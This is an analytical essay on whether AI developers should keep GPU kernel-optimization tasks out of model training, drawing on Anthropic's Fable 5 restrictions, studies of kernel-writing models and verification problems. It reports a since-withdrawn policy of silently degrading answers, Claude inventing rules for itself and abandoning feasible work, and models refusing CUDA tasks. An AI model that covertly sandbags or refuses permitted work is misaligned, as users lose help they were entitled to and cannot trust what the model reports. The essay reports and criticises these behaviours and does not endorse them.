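Anthropic has already tried to draw a line by purpose. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners, uses the same weights with some safeguards removed. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). At launch, when a classifier detected such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

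The system card also described a restriction on "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic has since replaced the original text, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves it. The original text listed "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design" as examples. Pretraining pipelines prepare data and feed it to a model in the first stage of training, distributed training infrastructure spreads the work over many chips, and ML accelerators are chips built for machine learning.

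For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer but give less effective help, and the restriction would "not be visible to the user". The card listed three methods Anthropic could use: altering the prompt before the model read it, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour, or applying a small set of additional trained weights.

Kernels are not among the examples, so a reader has to infer their status from the rest of the wording. The weather model is clearly outside the restriction, and so is the AMD port, since recommendation models are not language models. A company's forward attention kernel is probably outside it too. The frontier lab's fused kernel is much closer to being covered, especially if it also moves data between GPUs, as Cursor's does, because that makes it part of the infrastructure for distributed training. The compiler pass could serve that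 infrastructure or any other program. The safety group is building a pretraining pipeline, but not for a frontier model. A classifier that sees only a piece of the code may be unable to tell whether the pipeline is for a frontier model.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it was concerned that Claude could help other developers build powerful AI systems without matching safeguards, though it said it was still unsure how severe this risk was. Second, its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical restriction would apply even to the customers most willing to break those terms.

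According to the same system card, Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Anthropic restricted this work even though its tests had not shown a dramatic acceleration. That is consistent with caution about smaller gains, but the card includes no estimate of how much the restriction would slow anyone down.

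### The reaction and the reversal

According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers still objected strongly, because none of them could tell whether it affected their own work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried the restriction would interfere with academic testing of the model and public-interest AI research.

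Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, distinguished between the restriction and its secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they frustrated users. He asked why AI research didn't get a similar classifier, and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told is itself misaligned. The different treatment made him suspect that Anthropic was mainly protecting its competitive position.

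Goldman quotes three other critics, who objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

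Neyshabur's objection depends on how accurately the restriction is applied. Its wording targeted frontier language model development, so it should not have covered a specialized model for cancer research. Howard's objection concerns who is exempt, so it would hold even if the classifier never made a mistake.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, argues that Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons to keep others from using its models to develop frontier systems, whether its motive was safety, competition or both. But the review calls the policy's original design a serious mistake, which it says Anthropic fixed within 48 hours.

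Anthropic announced the change on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Its revised system card, dated 11 June, puts frontier LLM development under the same kind of visible safeguard as the other restricted topics. In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Opus model answers these requests, and the app tells the user which model it is. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, but companies using the API can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

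The examples of restricted work stayed the same and still do not include kernels. Anthropic added that the classifiers target this work narrowly and should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. In a note added to his article, Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

Anthropic warned that the visible version could produce more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifier blocks. These are hard to avoid when the targeted work is so rare. Suppose 300 of every million requests, or 0.03 percent, concern frontier LLM development. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them finds 270. If it also blocks 0.1 percent of the other requests, it stops about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly four in five of the requests it blocks are harmless.

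Fable 5's other filters made obvious mistakes at first. Understanding AI reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had favored wide coverage over precision to release the model sooner. Filters for kernel work are at particular risk of similar mistakes, because the code for a harmless training job can look the same as that for a frontier one.

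A visible switch limits the harm from a mistake, because the user knows what happened, can report it, and still gets help from a capable model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 wrote correct kernels for most tasks. But a lab that the restriction is meant to stop gets the same help, so the switch can only slow it down.

There is little direct evidence of how the restriction affected GPU programmers. The public complaints mostly concern AI research in general or long machine-learning projects. The refusals that the CUDA Agent team reported came from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, before Fable 5 came out.

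### From blocking requests to changing the model

In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share an underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 now answers blocked requests about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology. The 55 percent figure doesn't show whether mistakes about AI development also became rarer.

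Anthropic also changed how it trains the model. The company says the change holds back certain capabilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users", 2026). The change is not supposed to interfere with ordinary programming, hardware development or conventional machine-learning research.

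Kernel optimization could fall on either side of that description. It is a form of programming that depends on knowledge of hardware, but it can also directly speed up the creation of a new AI system. The description's treatment of hardware is also hard to reconcile with the June wording, which named accelerator design as restricted work. However, one text describes a safeguard on requests and the other a safeguard on training, so Anthropic may intend them to cover different things.

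Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, said the company had trained Fable 5.2 to stay close to Opus 5.5 in language-model research, according to Infobae. Opus 5.5 had come out only about seven weeks earlier, so customers would keep roughly the research help they already had and miss the next improvement.

This is the closest example so far to exclusion at a frontier developer, because the restriction is part of the model's training. It may not be exclusion, though, since Anthropic could have trained the model to perform worse on some research tasks, or used another method, instead of leaving those tasks out. Neither news report explains which method Anthropic used, and neither mentions kernels.

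A change to the weights also lacks some advantages of a classifier. It applies to everyone who uses the model, so Anthropic can't lift it for an approved safety group as it can with a classifier. It also produces no message when it affects an answer, so a user whose project stalls can't easily tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary failure.

Users ran into this problem in November, when some accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained it to do so. He blamed excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too strictly. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its own work and in models without the new training, including Opus 5.5.

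The company's tests confirm that Mythos 5.2 often stops early. On open-ended research tasks, it gave up without running an experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions, according to the Russian report. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. Better instructions reduced the problem, which supports Arbus's explanation but doesn't rule out that the training change also contributed. Comparing the model with a copy trained without the change would help separate the two causes.

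Some coverage described the June policy as if it were still in force. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) cited the system card of 9 June and reported that Anthropic had added hidden restrictions to Fable 5. Anthropic had withdrawn those restrictions more than five months earlier. Users now see a message when a request is blocked, and in some cases another model answers it.

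Anthropic's assessment of the underlying risk has also changed. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that by November METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by about 1.9x, and possibly by as much as 3x. The estimate concerns a newer internal model, not Mythos 5.2. Anthropic then disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had reached its own threshold for accelerated AI research, based on the progress it expected from future models.

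METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one customers received. The blogger thezvi considers it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model to keep it below the twofold-acceleration threshold. This is speculation, and a wish to avoid helping other developers would also explain the change. Either way, Anthropic has a more capable model for its own research than the one it sells, which is the imbalance Howard objected to in June.

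## Should kernel tasks be left out of training?

The argument for exclusion has six premises:

1. Training on kernel tasks makes models better at kernel work.
2. Better kernel work speeds up AI development by a meaningful amount.
3. Faster AI development adds to the risk from AI.
4. A model that never trains on kernel tasks stays weak at kernel work.
5. Everyone else who needs fast kernels can bear the cost.
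6. Outsiders can check that a developer has left the tasks out.

All six have to hold, at least roughly. If exclusion doesn't slow AI development, it has no benefit to offset its drawbacks, and a promise that nobody can check would mainly bind honest companies.

### Training works, and faster kernels help

Specialised training makes models better at writing kernels. Kevin, Dr. Kernel and KernelZero all wrote correct kernels more often after it, and CUDA Agent beat torch.compile far more often than did the general models that Dai and colleagues tested. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) reports gains on AMD's chips too. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, initially wrote correct kernels for 9 of 184 tasks. A cold start raised this to 19, and multi-turn RL raised it to 61. The general models used for comparison wrote correct kernels for 55 (Claude), 43 (Gemini) and 28 (GPT-5).

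An 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms far larger ones has evidently learned something from training on kernel tasks. But the benefit is limited, because a correct kernel isn't necessarily a fast one and general models keep improving. Claude also did better than the trained model on the 84 tasks rated very hard, with 18 correct kernels to 13.

The effect on AI development is less certain. Cursor's 41 percent gain in training throughput suggests it can be large, but Google's kernel saved 1 percent of Gemini's training time. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) put kernels from five AI agents into complete models and compared them with kernels already used in production. Speed-ups of 1.6x to 6.6x for individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25x for a whole model, and only 20 percent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. The tests cover inference rather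 than training, and an engineer could probably repair some of the failures. A gain of 1.25x would still be worth a great deal to a large lab, so the premise holds, but scores for individual kernels greatly exaggerate the effect.

### Would slower progress be safer?

Anthropic's risk policy supports the claim that speed adds to risk. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic names AI as a field in which automated research could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Kernel work is a kind of engineering, and Anthropic reports that AI already speeds up the company's work, mainly in engineering rather than research judgment.

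Some safety work takes human time, so faster chips do not speed it up. Before Anthropic released Opus 5, the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and 10a Labs spent about 16. If new models arrive more often, testers have less time for each one.

But faster kernels also help safety work. A detector screens all traffic to Opus 5 for dangerous cybersecurity requests by reading the model's internal activations, and sends suspicious conversations to a second language model for a decision. Faster kernels would lower the cost of running such checks. A safety group that trains small models on rented GPUs would also finish its experiments sooner. Leaving kernel tasks out of training could therefore do as much harm as good if safety research is held back by a shortage of GPUs, though slower progress helps if the main limits are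 people and calendar time. Both limits exist, so it is plausible that slower progress helps safety work, but not every kind equally.

Kernel optimization is also only one way AI can speed up its own development. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement*, a blog essay, lists ten kinds of work that AI could do to help build its successors, such as fixing bugs, running experiments, cleaning data and designing chips. Kernel optimization belongs to one of them, software tasks with results that are easy to check. The author expects very rapid gains if AI enters its most productive stage in many of these areas at once, though the essay relies on guesses about each area, not measurements. If so, each contribution matters more, but a lab that left kernel tasks out would still have nine other kinds of work to automate.

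A simple calculation gives a rough upper limit on the time exclusion could buy. Suppose a lab would get a training speed-up of g immediately with AI help, but has to wait d days for it without that help. In those d days it does an amount of training that the faster system would have finished in d/g days. It therefore falls behind by

days lost = d · (1 − 1/g)

A 90-day delay loses 26 days with a 1.41x speed-up like Cursor's, and less than one day with a 1.01x speed-up like Google's. The real loss would usually be smaller, because a model without kernel training could still provide some of the help and AI progress depends on more than training speed. An extra 26 days could be valuable to people testing a dangerous model, but is too little time for most legislation.

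### What a model learns without kernel tasks

A developer could leave kernel exercises out of reinforcement learning but keep kernel code in the pretraining text. Dai and colleagues put CUDA code at less than 0.01 percent of pretraining data. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, for example, 0.01 percent would be 1.5 billion tokens. ByteDance's Seed1.6 beat torch.compile on 27.2 percent of tasks before the team trained it on kernels.

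A stricter exclusion would remove kernel code from the training data as well as kernel tasks. CUDA files are easy to find because they have their own file extension, but Triton kernels are ordinary Python files. Textbooks and forum posts also explain tiling without containing a complete kernel. A filter that caught all of this would also remove much of the text from which a model learns how computers work.

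Models can also gain skills from training on other tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Of these, 1,000 involved changing an existing codebase and 700 involved producing something in a command-line environment. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On SWE-Marathon, which includes machine learning engineering and algorithm optimization, it completed 5 of 20 long projects, up from 1 before the training.

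Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt still passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. The model had missed a requirement, broken something that used to work, or tested only the cases its own code handled. The trained model avoided these mistakes. They conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge, and that training mostly taught it how to finish a job.

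Kernel work calls for the same habits, so training on general programming tasks would probably improve it. But none of the six benchmarks tests kernel writing, and each result comes from a single run. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, tested whether training on some machine learning engineering tasks improves performance on others. They had a language model generate 555 small research tasks and trained three Qwen3 models to imitate GPT-5's better attempts. The trained models improved on tasks from three other benchmarks. On one of these, MLAgentBench, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, although scores varied widely between runs. Machine learning engineering tasks are closer to kernel work than ordinary programming is, and a lab that wants AI to help with research has good reason to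 train on them.

A model can also gain knowledge from written advice. In *MetaKernelBench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 74 kernel problems in one programming language and write notes, without code, on what they had learned. Each model then attempted the same problems from scratch in a second language, with its own notes in the prompt. When the first-language attempt had gone better than the model's unaided attempt in the second language, the notes improved the result in 71 percent of cases. When it had gone worse, the notes harmed the result in 54 percent. Engineers could probably use a better model's notes to restore some skill to a model trained without kernel tasks, but the study did not test notes passed between different models.

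| Study | What the model received | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | RL on 1,700 programming tasks | SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 projects before, 5 after |
| Mehta and colleagues | RL on 1,700 programming tasks | Terminal-Bench 3, difficult tasks in seven fields | 1.4% before, 12.1% after |
| Cai and colleagues | Imitation of GPT-5 on research tasks | MLAgentBench, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.126 before, 0.420 after |
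| Chen and colleagues | Notes from another kernel language, no training | The same kernel problems | −19% to +29%, depending on model and direction |

There is no comparable measurement of transfer in the opposite direction, from kernel training to general programming. *LEAP* (2026) reports on a training method used for both, but with a separate training run for each. If transfer in this direction is strong, excluding kernel tasks would slow AI research more than the loss of fast kernels alone would, but it would also make coding assistants worse for everyone.

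### Adding the skill back

Developers can add kernel-writing skill after a model's original training. The LEAP team used CUDA Agent's 6,000 public tasks, with eight B200s for training and sixteen A100s for checking kernels. Many companies can afford that much hardware. Liu and colleagues have published Dr. Kernel's environment, code, data and models, which other teams can build on.

Open-weight models already write good kernels, and a new rule would not remove the copies people have downloaded. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced correct kernels for 90.5 percent of problems in CuTe DSL, NVIDIA's Python-based language for low-level GPU programming. Those kernels averaged 4.4 times the speed of PyTorch run as written. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol got 98.6 percent right, with an average of 3.9 times.

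Human guidance can also make up for some missing skill. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that general coding agents wrote kernels that ran substantially faster than those in FlashInfer, an inference library. People redirected the agents when they got stuck but did not write or edit any kernel code. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a contest in which agents did better on every kernel when experts directed them than when they worked alone. The models behind these agents may have trained on kernel tasks, so a model trained without such tasks might need much more guidance.

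Supporters of excluding kernel tasks can reply that frontier labs matter most, and that no public 8-billion-parameter model can redesign a training system. That is a fair point about large projects such as Cursor's. But a frontier lab can use public models and hire kernel experts, so it can recover the lost skill more easily than most labs.

### The Claude Opus 5 precedent

Anthropic has already left out training on one kind of dangerous task. In the system card for Opus 5, it states that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. The card compares Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with the stronger Mythos 5. The last column below shows how much of the gap between those two models Opus 5 closed:

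share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a serious crash in an open-source program | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards an attack on a browser engine, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox 147: complete working attacks | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
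| CyScenarioBench: attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses, but clearly worse at turning them into complete attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged that an early version of Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly protected company networks. That version completed one simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts.

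If leaving out cyber training was meant to keep Opus 5's cyber ability at the level of Opus 4.8, it failed. It may still have kept Opus 5 below Mythos 5, but comparing the two can't isolate the effect of cyber training because they are different models. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card, thezvi suspects that Opus 5's smaller size also held it back. He thinks that using a smaller model without cyber training can gain some time, but that the approach "won't work for long".

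Anthropic didn't rely on the missing training either. It gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, though it let users look for weaknesses in source code.

Biology is a poorer precedent. Thezvi writes that Anthropic avoided relevant training there too, but Anthropic does not mention this in the card's section on chemical and biological risks. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 more dangerous than Opus 5, because Opus 5 wasted time checking its own work on long projects. In one trial, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 proteins it was asked to design, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another.

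Leaving out kernel tasks might affect a model differently than leaving out computer security tasks. If public text contains less about kernels than about security, a model would pick up less kernel skill without special training. But kernel work overlaps heavily with the programming and machine learning engineering that developers want their models to learn. The security precedent suggests that exclusion would weaken a model most on long, difficult projects, and that each new generation of models would regain part of the lost skill.

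### The cost to other users

Leaving kernel tasks out of training would hurt users of AMD's chips and of unusual models the most. Companies with mainstream set-ups would lose less because they could use libraries, compilers and narrow tuners, and experts could direct general agents where those tools are inadequate.

This defence weakens another part of the case for exclusion, because if general agents remain good enough for other users, they are probably good enough for frontier labs too. The more effective exclusion is, the more it harms everyone else. The harm may be bearable for the economy as a whole, but a frontier lab can afford kernel engineers and a small company or university group often can't, so exclusion would probably harm small users more than the labs it is meant to slow down.

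### What an inspector could see

Readers can learn almost nothing from public documents about whether a model was trained on kernel tasks. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, a description that would be accurate whether or not the data included kernel tasks.

An inspector inside the company could search the training tasks for CUDA and Triton code. Dai and colleagues used a similar method to keep KernelBench out of their training data. Their software compared the structure of each program with KernelBench's programs and removed any with a similarity above 0.9. Such a tool could find copies of known kernel tasks but would miss new ones.

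Many tasks are also borderline cases. A request to speed up a codebase might involve a kernel, as might a contest to train a small language model quickly. Synthetic data could include another model's successful kernel sessions. The inspector would need a rule for these cases and access to the data itself, not just a list of dataset names.

Small sets of tasks are especially hard to find by hand. If 6,000 of the million tasks in a training mix are about kernels, an inspector who reads 500 tasks at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one kernel task. If only 100 are about kernels, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the inspector would have to read about 30,000 tasks to raise it to 95 percent. Yet Makora's training of GPT-5 showed that 100 tasks can be enough to matter.

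Software can read every task only if the company hands over a complete list. To catch omissions, the inspector would have to match the list against records of what the company's GPUs did during training. The 128 GPUs that ByteDance's team used to test kernels would stand out in a small laboratory but be easy to overlook in a company with tens of thousands.

Testing the finished model wouldn't show whether a company had kept a promise to leave kernel tasks out of training. Opus 5's cyber results show that a model can score highly on a subject it wasn't deliberately trained on, so a high kernel score doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. A low score is inconclusive too, because a model can refuse a task it is able to do, as GPT-5 may have done with CUDA.

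Inspectors would also have to examine models that the company never releases, such as the stronger version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested. If a company removed kernel tasks only from the training of its public models, its own development wouldn't slow down. Verification therefore requires continuing access to internal models, data and computing records. Such access is physically possible, but no company would grant it to outsiders without strong protection for its trade secrets.

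### One company acting alone

By the figures used earlier, a lab that left kernel tasks out of training for all its models could fall up to 26 days behind a rival that kept them and got a gain like Cursor's 90 days sooner. It would also lose customers who want help with kernels. If the lab is more careful about safety than its rivals, the delay could leave a less careful company in the lead.

A lab that left kernel tasks out of training might need fewer filters on AI development. Leaving out cyber training may have had a similar effect at Anthropic, which says, according to thezvi, that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. But Anthropic also relaxed its rule on source code and probably improved the classifiers. A lab that excluded kernel tasks would also learn how much kernel skill its models pick up anyway, and could publish the result.

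A lab could instead exclude the tasks only from its public models and keep a stronger model for internal use. The lab would lose little speed, while its customers, some of them competitors, would lose some help. Jeremy Howard criticized this imbalance in Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5. This approach might still limit how fast dangerous skills spread, but it wouldn't slow the leading lab.

An agreement among all the leading labs would remove the disadvantage of being the first to leave kernel tasks out. But each lab could gain up to the same 26 days by cheating, and inspectors would struggle to catch it. The agreement would need either good verification or a gain from cheating too small to tempt anyone. If the gain is that small, leaving the tasks out doesn't slow AI development much.

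### Alternatives to exclusion

Four other measures depend less on what a model learns in training, or use kernel skill in a more limited way.

| Measure | Would it slow frontier development? | Would the effect last? | Cost to other users | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A little | Probably not for long | Moderate, high for some | Only with deep access |
| Separate small kernel models | Hardly, unless labs can't use them | Only while general agents stay weak | Low | Only with deep access |
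| Kernel tasks for testing only | As much as exclusion | As long as exclusion | Same as exclusion | Test results yes, training mix no |
| Limits on internal use, with disclosure | Yes, if strict | While someone enforces them | Low | Partly, from company records |
| Limits on computing power | Yes | Better algorithms would weaken them | Low below the limit | More easily |

Developers could train small models only on kernel tasks and leave those tasks out of the training of their general agents. *AMDKernelVault* shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can compete with large general ones on AMD kernels. Ke and colleagues argue from KernelZero's results that specialised training can close much of the gap to far larger models. Hospitals and chip makers would still have useful tools, and general agents would have less of the skill they need to improve AI systems on their own.

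But the kernels would speed up a frontier lab's training just as much, whichever model wrote them. A general agent could also use the small model as a tool, so separating them would achieve little unless a person passed each job between the two. Small models also have limits. *Ask, Don't Equip* notes that models trained with RL in a fixed loop are competitive on single operations but fail on fused models, where some of the larger gains are.

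Developers could keep kernel tasks out of training and use them only to measure how much kernel skill models acquire from the rest of their training. This would show whether exclusion was working, and developers could adopt stricter measures if scores rose. They would first need to replace existing tests. Opus 5 reached a speed-up of 449x on Anthropic's kernel task, well above the 300x that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic no longer relies on its suite of such tasks to show that a model is below its risk threshold.

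Better tests would have to run the kernels inside full models. In Oliaro and colleagues' study, Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, at every level when the kernels ran alone, but KDA scored three times as high when the kernels ran inside full models. The organisers would also have to keep the tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train on them.

A lab could let customers use its models for kernel work but limit how much its own agents do on training systems, where faster kernels would speed up frontier AI. It could also report how many kernels those agents wrote and how much training time they saved. Some of the necessary records already exist, since Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models.

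Such a rule needs to define AI work so that a token human approval doesn't exempt it. If an agent writes a kernel and an engineer only clicks a button to approve it, development speeds up almost as much as it would with no engineer. Reporting the time saved avoids some of this problem, because that measure doesn't depend on who approved the code. Anthropic says it publishes only limited information about its internal measures of AI-driven acceleration, for competitive reasons, so disclosure would probably have to be compulsory or go to a regulator in confidence.

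A government could limit the computing power used in a training run and let anyone write kernels. The limit's effect wouldn't depend on whether models learn kernel skills from other training, and chips and electricity are easier to track than training tasks. Companies with small training runs would be unaffected. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power each year, so the government would have to keep lowering the limit.

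The effect of faster kernels on such a limit depends on its unit of measurement. If the limit is set in GPU-hours, a 41 percent gain in throughput lets a lab do 41 percent more training without exceeding it. If the limit is set in arithmetic operations, a lab already at the limit could finish a training run sooner and more cheaply but could not make the run larger, because a faster kernel usually does about the same arithmetic in less time.
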